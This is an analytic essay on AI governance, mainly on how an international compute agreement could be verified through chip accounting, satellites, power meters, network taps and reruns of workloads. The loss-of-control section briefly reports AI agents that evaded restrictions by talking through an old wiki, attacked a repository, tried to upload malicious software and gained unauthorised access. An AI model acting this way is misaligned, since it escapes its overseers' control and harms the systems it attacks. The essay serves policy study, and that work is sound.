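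By November Trump's tone was more cautious. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that required very careful management. He then opposed any form of "robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the same wording, from White House press pool reports, and notes that Trump did not name a specific rule.

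However, Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the phrase as "globalist regulation". A president who opposes only "globalist" rules might still accept strict American ones. In both versions, Trump also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" AI and promised not to allow it, which leaves little room for the kind of treaty MIRI wants.

The administration is not always hands-off, though. Days before the speech, it tightened the rules on Chinese access to American chips, and it has intervened in the release of American models. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest measure, but they oppose government control over which models companies may release. They also call for large public investments in resilience, which require more from a government than declining to regulate.

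### Does resilience help against loss of control?

Many of these defences work equally well against misuse and loss of control. A server without known flaws is harder for either a criminal or a runaway agent to break into. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss further incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), an essay that seeks a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. In one, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. In another, they attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. Better repository security would help against such an attack whatever the agents' goals.

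The comparison with fuzzers holds only if defenders have tools as good as the attacker's. In July, Hugging Face did not, because it had only a public model to investigate an attack by an unreleased one. If developers' internal models become even more capable than public ones, outside defenders will be at a greater disadvantage.

Slow deployment also offers little protection inside an AI company. The company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. Operators cannot rely on limiting a system's access either, because the July agents gained access that nobody had given them.

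Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that they don't propose to rely on resilience alone. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published in November, they call for a broad set of defences in which alignment is one part and resilience "must become central". They can also argue that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal, and OpenAI's own findings about its production set-up support this. But OpenAI did not use that set-up in the tests, although it was available, so someone still has to make sure that developers take these precautions.

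### Is there time to adapt?

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete grows roughly tenfold in a year at the rate METR measured. A hospital that takes several years to replace its software would face much more capable attackers before it finished. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to soften AI's effect on jobs, but that slowness would also delay the defences they recommend.

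The greatest challenge to their view is recursive self-improvement. In the remarks O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan did not expect it to break the usual slow pattern. He was more cautious in July 2026, when he defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break with the past. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but a company could still lose control of a system even if the effect on jobs were slow.

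Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This fits METR's results on tasks that call for judgement. But AI has already sped up Anthropic's work while people still make the important decisions, so it can shorten the time available for adaptation well before it can do good research alone.

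*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier inventions. It still says that Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider AI a normal technology, may be right about policy, because a country facing such an unusual technology cannot safely slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) published in November, Ege Erdil put the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. These are personal estimates, but even the lower one is too high for a government to prepare only for gradual change.

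Resilience would be worthwhile whether change is gradual or sudden, but it is harder to decide what to add in case it is sudden. Kapoor and Narayanan already support requirements for transparency and auditing, and legal protection for outside safety researchers. If those requirements covered internal models, they would overlap with much of Amodei's programme. The two sides would still disagree about whether officials should be allowed to stop a model before it has harmed anyone.

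## Can undeclared chips and data centres be found?

Better software security is useful whether or not a rival has a secret data centre, but a limit on compute can be enforced only on chips that somebody can find. A government could open most of its data centres to inspectors and still train a forbidden model in an undeclared one.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements. They concluded that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Investigators can either track chips from the factory or look for the data centres themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracking chips, because few companies make them and a covert data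 centre may be hard to spot.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

The count would start with production records. TSMC makes almost all the processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Auditors could check these companies' records against each other, since Nvidia cannot sell more chips than its suppliers have packaged.

China's own factories are the main gap, because foreigners cannot audit them without China's consent. Their output is still small, which IFP estimated at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and projected at 1 to 2 percent for 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today.

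Auditors would then use sales records to trace each chip to its owner and, if possible, to a building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has begun doing this with public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has found the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, which count a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government with access to company records should be able to locate many more.

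Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, though that is a rough judgement.

Knowing who owns chips does not always reveal where they are. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went.

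Servers around the world could also work out a chip's rough location by exchanging signals with it and measuring the delays. The proposed Chip Security Act, which IFP supports, would require location checks on American chips. But MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that a current chip uses to identify itself, and then fake the chip's location.

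Inspectors would therefore have to visit the declared sites, as American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases under the START treaties. They would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to show whether anyone later moved the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes comparing data centres with their designs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room full of chips. Inspectors could begin all of this with existing technology if the host country let them in.

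The auditors could then estimate how many chips were missing:

missing chips = chips produced − chips counted at declared sites − chips confirmed as scrapped

The result would never be exact. A 1 percent error in a stock of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, and a state that wanted to hide some could falsely report them as broken.

### Searching for the missing chips

National technical means are ways for one state to check on another without its permission, such as satellites and spying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from methods that the suspected state must approve, such as inspections.

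Data centres can usually be identified on satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have such equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify. One with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

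The researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether software could recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four sites below that size. Four sites are too few to determine the exact detection limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on building permits and company statements. But the images do not show who is using a data centre. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI points out that deals between AI companies and cloud providers are sometimes secret. The customer may also be in another country. According to IFP, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model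 on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Electricity records can help investigators find a hidden AI data centre if the local utility cooperates. An AI data centre draws steady power day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. If the hidden site draws 10 MW or more, investigators would have to distinguish it from an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, as well as cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

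The researchers, equipment sellers and cooling technicians needed to build and run a data centre might reveal one that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing them, and having police pose as buyers or sellers of chips to get inside smuggling networks. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to combine human sources, intercepted communications, satellite images and supply-chain records. It expects the agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments struck a deal before better verification technology was ready.

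Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If records, satellites and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, and their failures were unrelated, the site would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. But a small cluster of smuggled chips would be more likely to escape, because it is both absent from the records and invisible to satellites.

### How detection depends on the size of a training run

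Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. The chip and its share of the building draw 1.4 kW. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the chips it needs.

| Size of the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Comparable site |
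|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 290,000 | 400 MW | One of the largest AI data centres |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 29,000 | 40 MW | A data centre that satellites should find |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2,900 | 4 MW | A site that satellites may well miss |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 290 | 0.4 MW | Three shipping containers |
| 10²² FLOP | about 3 | 4 kW | Part of one server |

For comparison, xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, required about 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Scher and colleagues assume that each chip does more than twice as much useful work as in this example, which would cut the number of chips and the power needed in every row by more than half.

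Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, one would ban runs above 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴. A state could police a limit of 10²⁷ largely from outside, because a violator would need an enormous building and as much electricity as a power station produces. Satellites would be almost useless for policing a limit of 10²⁴, so inspectors would have to know where nearly every chip was. MIRI's draft therefore requires even small clusters to be registered. A run of 10²² FLOP could be done on three chips, which nobody could find by searching, so a limit that low would depend on developers' honesty and on informants.

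A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is a borderline case, because a violator can use fewer chips for longer. A site drawing just under 10 MW could hold about 7,100 of these chips, which would perform only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days but about 9 × 10²⁵ in a year.

Better chips will also make hidden sites smaller. Computing power per watt in AI supercomputers has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 40 MW today would need less than 10 MW in about five years, even with no improvement in training methods. A hidden project would find it much harder to obtain the more efficient chips once an agreement tracked all new ones, so each year of delay before then makes hidden sites harder to find.

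### Chips sold before an agreement

Tracking new chips does not reveal where the old ones went. Many chips can be smuggled even when a powerful government is trying to prevent it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

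Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted or that have gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold, and gave 700,000 after allowing for sales outside that market.

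The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but the first depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI based that rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It allows that the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, so the totals could differ by a factor of eight. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds similarly wide variation in estimates of the country's total compute, and argues that the United States should monitor cloud companies more closely.

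Together, 660,000 chips like those in the example could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. But the smuggled chips belong to many buyers. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. An order of that size is unlikely to break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could supply a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

An agreement would make some of these chips easier to find. Selling them is legal inside China, so the Chinese government has had little reason to search for them. If it wanted to comply, it could question the dealers and inspect the buyers. But if it intended to cheat, smuggled chips would be among the best to leave undeclared, because the sellers' records often place them in another country.

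Koopmanschap and Barten note that states would have to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began, if every new chip went to a monitored site. States can make that search easier by keeping good records of chip sales and locations now, even if they never sign an agreement.

### Work spread over many small sites

A violator could also split a training run across several sites. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that newer training methods need less communication between chips, which makes it easier to use separate clusters. The 29,000 chips in the example could go into 29 buildings of 1,000 each. Each building would draw about 1.4 MW and look much like a supermarket or hospital from above.

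Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. But dividing the work among smaller sites does not reduce the number of missing chips, so it helps developers evade satellites more than it helps them evade chip accounting. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

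More sites also mean more landlords, suppliers and technicians who could expose the project. But each small site has fewer staff and leaves fewer public traces, and a government that controlled all the sites could claim they held ordinary university or company computers.

### Military facilities

Governments are least likely to admit foreign inspectors to military sites, and in China military and civilian work on AI overlap. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a state-directed campaign that combines building AI infrastructure with "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between the two sectors. An inspector therefore could not assume that all commercial sites are civilian, though this does not show that any particular company runs a secret data centre for the army.

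A state can keep aircraft away from a military base, but satellites can photograph it without permission and might find a large data centre there. Heavy use of electricity and cooling would not prove that there was one, because a base has other reasons to use both. If TSMC made the chips, its production records would at least show that they were missing. Chips that a Chinese factory delivered directly to the army would not appear in any foreign record, which makes the small size of China's chip industry especially important.

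An army might agree to let inspectors count its chips but not see what the chips were computing. The count would limit the number of missing chips, but the army could still use the declared ones to train a forbidden model.

### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project is optimistic and, in its Plan A, expects inspectors to miss only 1.5 percent of existing chips. As Astral Codex Ten explains, most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

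The project's more detailed estimate, quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent range). The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later discovery. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal. A diversion counts as successful if the United States has strong suspicions but no unambiguous evidence. Members of the project had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

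Epoch AI's figures put China's share of the world's compute at roughly 9 percent, so 1.4 percent of the world's compute would be about 15 percent of China's. The detailed estimate therefore does not support Astral Codex Ten's stronger statement that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's own chips under inspection.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is also optimistic, despite making deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing new monitoring hardware.

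Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical about finding chips that a state actively conceals. They think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. They draw on public research, so they may underestimate what intelligence agencies can find. But they also leave out legal and political obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so the problem could be harder than they suggest.

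Friedman's more basic objection to Plan A, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, and the inspectors and equipment used to check them. If the initial declarations omit some chips, later checks may confirm that no declared chip has moved while the undeclared ones remain in use. The objection is stronger for chips made in China than for those made by TSMC, whose records give investigators a separate figure to compare with the declaration.

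These estimates also need to be compared with the number of chips required for the runs an agreement is trying to prevent. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain hidden, enough for ten simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out even one such run, inspectors would have to account for all but about one chip in 700. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they could miss only about one in 70,000.

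Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because the participating countries would keep developing AI with far more compute than any secret project would have. MIRI's proposed halt would not provide that advantage, so it would have to rely less on counting every chip than on governments' fear of being exposed by an informant or a foreign intelligence service.

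## Can outsiders tell what declared chips are being used for?

Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still need to know what the chips were computing. An operator can use the same cluster to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers.

Workload verification means checking what kind of computation a set of chips has performed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The United States, the European Union and China have all adopted measures requiring developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports cannot replace outside checks.

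The owner could show what the chips are being used for by letting inspectors examine the code, data and weights, but a rival could then copy the model. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Lawfare describes a cryptographic method that might avoid this problem. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other party sees only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Most proposals for workload verification aim for something similar.

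### Limits on the links between chips

One option is to make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors do not have to detect them. When thousands of chips train a model together, groups of chips work on different data and must keep exchanging gradients, the calculated changes to the weights. Groups that serve a chatbot only need to receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore require owners to divide a data centre into pods, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a looser version, with an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or how much data they can exchange.

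Scher and Thiergart calculate a possible limit from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta did most of the training in groups of 128 H100s. A full set of gradients takes up about 810 GB, and each group had to send one every 6.2 seconds:

810 GB / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second

A pod of the same size that runs the finished model needs at most about 85 KB of text per second, 1.5 million times less than training needs. Newer training methods narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator could compress the gradients a hundredfold and exchange them a hundredth as often, which would reduce training traffic to about 13 MB per second. They suggest a limit of 125 KB per second, which is enough for text but about a hundred times too slow for even this kind of training.

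Inspectors would check cables and install cameras but would not see any code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart think states could implement the method in less than two years. The method would inconvenience legitimate users, since loading the Llama model through such a slow link would take about 75 days. Operators would need occasional supervised periods of faster traffic, and services that handle images or video might need separate rules.

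The limit does not stop training inside a single pod. At the speed assumed in the earlier table of training runs, 128 chips could perform about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days and 1.6 × 10²⁴ in a year. The first figure exceeds the limit for post-training in MIRI's draft treaty, and the second exceeds its limit for training in general. Pods are therefore better suited to enforcing a higher limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

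Limits on links also do little to restrict inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may come to use most of their training compute to run models that produce data for other models, which such limits would barely slow. A company could also run many copies of an existing model to do AI research, since the copies could work together by exchanging text.

### Measuring electricity

During a large training run, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, and they usually repeat this cycle about once a second. A meter on the cable into the building could detect this cycle without any access to the chips.

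Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether AI training can be detected from a datacentre's power use. When the operator did not try to hide, their software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They then tried eight ways of disguising a run, and only one worked well. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but with a full day of readings the software still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also required about two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

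These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, so real ones may be harder to monitor. The meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so it would raise the alarm for other work with a similar cycle and might miss a training method without one.

A sensor closer to the chip can pick up more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip. In earlier experiments, researchers had used examples to teach software to recognise training. The software was 97 or 98 percent accurate on ordinary work, but its detection rate fell as low as 43 percent when training was disguised in certain ways. Kimpson instead recorded the chip doing permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different.

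The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If the operator runs some training while inspectors make the reference recording, the software can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it. Kimpson tested the method with a very small model, with 168 million weights, on a single chip. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 produced false alarms at the same rate as in that test, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on one false alarm, but inspectors would clearly have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

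### Recording network traffic

Electricity readings may show that chips are being used to train a model, but not which model or for what purpose. Network traffic shows more, because it includes the instructions, inputs and outputs. A device called a network tap can copy this traffic from a cable.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in three steps:

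1. The tap calculates a hash of each message, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the message would produce a different hash.
2. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the original messages. The operator also gets a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectors, to make sure that it leaks nothing else.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The operator must put the matching messages into a secure facility, where a program checks them against the work the operator declared.

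The inspectors never read the messages, and if the operator alters the record afterwards, a mismatch will reveal it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and similar equipment already handles very fast traffic on stock exchanges. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would add less than 0.01 percent to its cost.

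Taps on the outside links make it harder to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but they do not prevent the work itself. This helps if the result is a large model that the operator wants to use elsewhere. It helps less if the result is a better training method, which might fit into a few pages of text, or if the forbidden model stays in the building and does research there.

Taps on the links inside the data centre could record the exchange of gradients directly. They would have to handle far more traffic without slowing it down, so Cankaya would start with random samples. The taps would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the price of the data centre. Engineers still have to find out whether the optical links carry enough light for some to be diverted to make the copies.

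### Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declared job is to run it again. The operator logs every job, with the code and data needed to repeat it, and commits to the log by giving inspectors hashes of the entries. Inspectors pick some jobs at random. A data centre that both sides trust repeats those jobs and reports only whether the results match and whether the jobs obeyed the rules.

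Inspectors can check a small part of the log and still have a good chance of catching a violation. Suppose 1 percent of the logged jobs break the rule. Each random check then has a 99 percent chance of missing them, and the chance that 300 checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the log, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million jobs as for a hundred thousand. Rarer violations need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1 percent of the entries are false, inspectors need about 3,200 checks for a 96 percent chance of finding one.

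If an operator could log a whole training run as one job among 100,000, 300 checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of picking it. Inspectors should therefore divide the log into pieces that took equal amounts of computing time, so that a run that used 1 percent of the time would make up 1 percent of the pieces.

The calculation holds only if the log is complete. If the operator leaves out every forbidden job, inspectors could check all the entries and find nothing wrong. So they also need to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all the time the chips were running.

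Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which can work for 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the logged jobs account for 228 million, inspectors need evidence that the chips were idle for the other 12 million, which would be enough for a secret run of about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Power meters could provide that evidence. The operator might also hide a secret job by exaggerating how long a permitted one took, so inspectors must be able to estimate how long each job should take. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists making these estimates as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to defeat checks that rerun a job.

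#### When honest results differ

Repeating a job does not always give the same answer. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result, and that order depends on how busy the chips are. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same question produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word each time.

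Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates these small differences. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so they had the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers. More than 98 percent of the tokens then matched. Within 300 tokens, the test could reliably detect when an operator had secretly used a cheaper, less precise version of the model. Checking the text is also faster than generating it, often three to five times faster, because the chips can process all the tokens at once.

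This is good progress on verifying inference. Checking a training run is harder, because small numerical differences can build up over many steps. A match also doesn't show whether the use was permitted, so someone would still have to examine the text to see whether an approved model was doing forbidden AI research.

In principle, repeating the calculation could be replaced by a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the calculation was done correctly which reveals nothing else about it. But for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof would take about 18 days, after about 23 days of preparation.

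#### A data centre both sides trust

A model's owner must trust that the checking facility will not leak it, and the inspectors must trust that the owner has not rigged the machines. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order".

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system that is meant to work without any chip that both sides have to trust. Several independently sourced processors would repeat the security-critical calculations and compare the results. The secret data would stay at the guarded site, and only an answer in an agreed format could leave. Cankaya wants states to be able to install the system within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the AI hardware. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these design goals.

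The two sides would also need a procedure for disputes. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed a number in memory. Treating every mismatch as a violation would lead to false accusations that would soon destroy the agreement, while accepting every excuse would let a cheater blame the equipment. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of steps that reveal progressively more information and end with a finding of either error or malice.

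Cankaya proposes recording enough evidence to identify every calculation. A comment on the online version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, argues that rough methods of detecting training should come first, because an early warning only has to be good enough to prompt an investigation. That order seems better for an agreement that has to start soon, provided that inspectors can follow up the warnings.

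### Security features in the chips

Chips could also record their own work. Some recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while in use and can confirm to an outsider which program is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this adequate today for small-scale work of low sensitivity. An AI model that a government regards as a military secret would need much stronger protection.

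A record built into the chips could give inspectors more detail than any other method without showing them the data. It could also reveal violations smaller than a power meter's margin of error. But existing chips may not be secure enough, so their owners might have to replace them.

Another option is to put a separate security processor next to each existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the operator's log, or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Building equally strong protection into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years.

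Both approaches have to withstand attacks by a state that possesses the hardware. Its engineers can practise on identical equipment in secret and use an attack only when they are confident it works. The hardware might also have hidden flaws from the factory, so China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a security chip made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for checking chips, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

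Cankaya therefore assumes that guards, cameras and random inspections will remain necessary, and doubts that anyone will soon build equipment that reliably reveals tampering without them. But a state that wants to cheat secretly must get past every safeguard each time it tries, and a single failure could expose it. A state that no longer minded being caught could expel the inspectors, which no chip could prevent.

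### Six layers of verification

No single method is good enough against a determined state, so researchers combine them. In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposed six layers:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Most detailed view of what chips do | Serious security problems, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside each chip |
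| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated computations | Can be added to existing chips | Needs a trusted facility for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents in arms control | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May not need the other state's consent | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

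Together, the layers have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that no large data centres are hidden. A cheater would look for the weakest of these checks, so even perfect tests of declared models would be of little use if the operator could secretly train another model on the same chips.

The layers can make up for each other's weaknesses. Rerunning the logged computations can confirm the log's entries but cannot reveal a job that was left out. A power meter may show that the chips were busy when the log lists them as idle, though not what they were doing. A technician who helped conceal the work could explain it. If all the technicians kept the secret, the meters and taps would still produce a record.

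The layers are not completely independent, though. Taps and sensors both rely on a trusted facility to analyse their data and on guards to protect the equipment. A state that secretly gained control of the facility could defeat both the taps and the sensors.

The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 3,000 chips would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The scheme could therefore support a compute limit around that level or higher, but smaller jobs might go undetected because they fall within the margin of error. Those jobs matter for loss of control because an existing model can be dangerous when run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

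### When could the methods be ready?

The layers that rely on people could start first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

According to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, compliance with rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. States would need new monitoring hardware and at least one facility for checking the computations that both sides had verified.

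The forecast rests on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
2. Better methods may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve.
3. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

If any of these assumptions is too pessimistic, verification should be easier. But the timetable depends most on an optimistic assumption, that governments make a serious effort. The report expects less success with AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where it rates verification as limited even after five years.

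AI could also change a lot in a few years. If the trend METR measured continued for three years, models would be able to complete tasks about a thousand times longer than those they can complete now. An agreement that had to start sooner would depend mainly on power meters, simple limits on links, and people, including inspectors.

Researchers from China and Western countries have begun working on this problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), examines how the US and Chinese governments could turn broad aims into specific, checkable claims. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research,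 tests and talks with officials and companies. The paper shows that experts on both sides can discuss the subject in detail, but it does not commit either government to anything.

#### Prototypes and field tests

Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' test on a rack of H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The system is meant to support claims like "these chips are doing only inference" or "the model this company uses for its internal research has passed certain safety tests."

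Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a tougher trial, in which the startup is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s in total at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to show where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded on them. The institute's own security experts will try to defeat it. Lucid will not see their plans in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months.

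One of its targets is to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10 percent. That would help, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10 percent error could hide the work of 10,000. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors would need more precise measurements or another method to rule out a run of that size.

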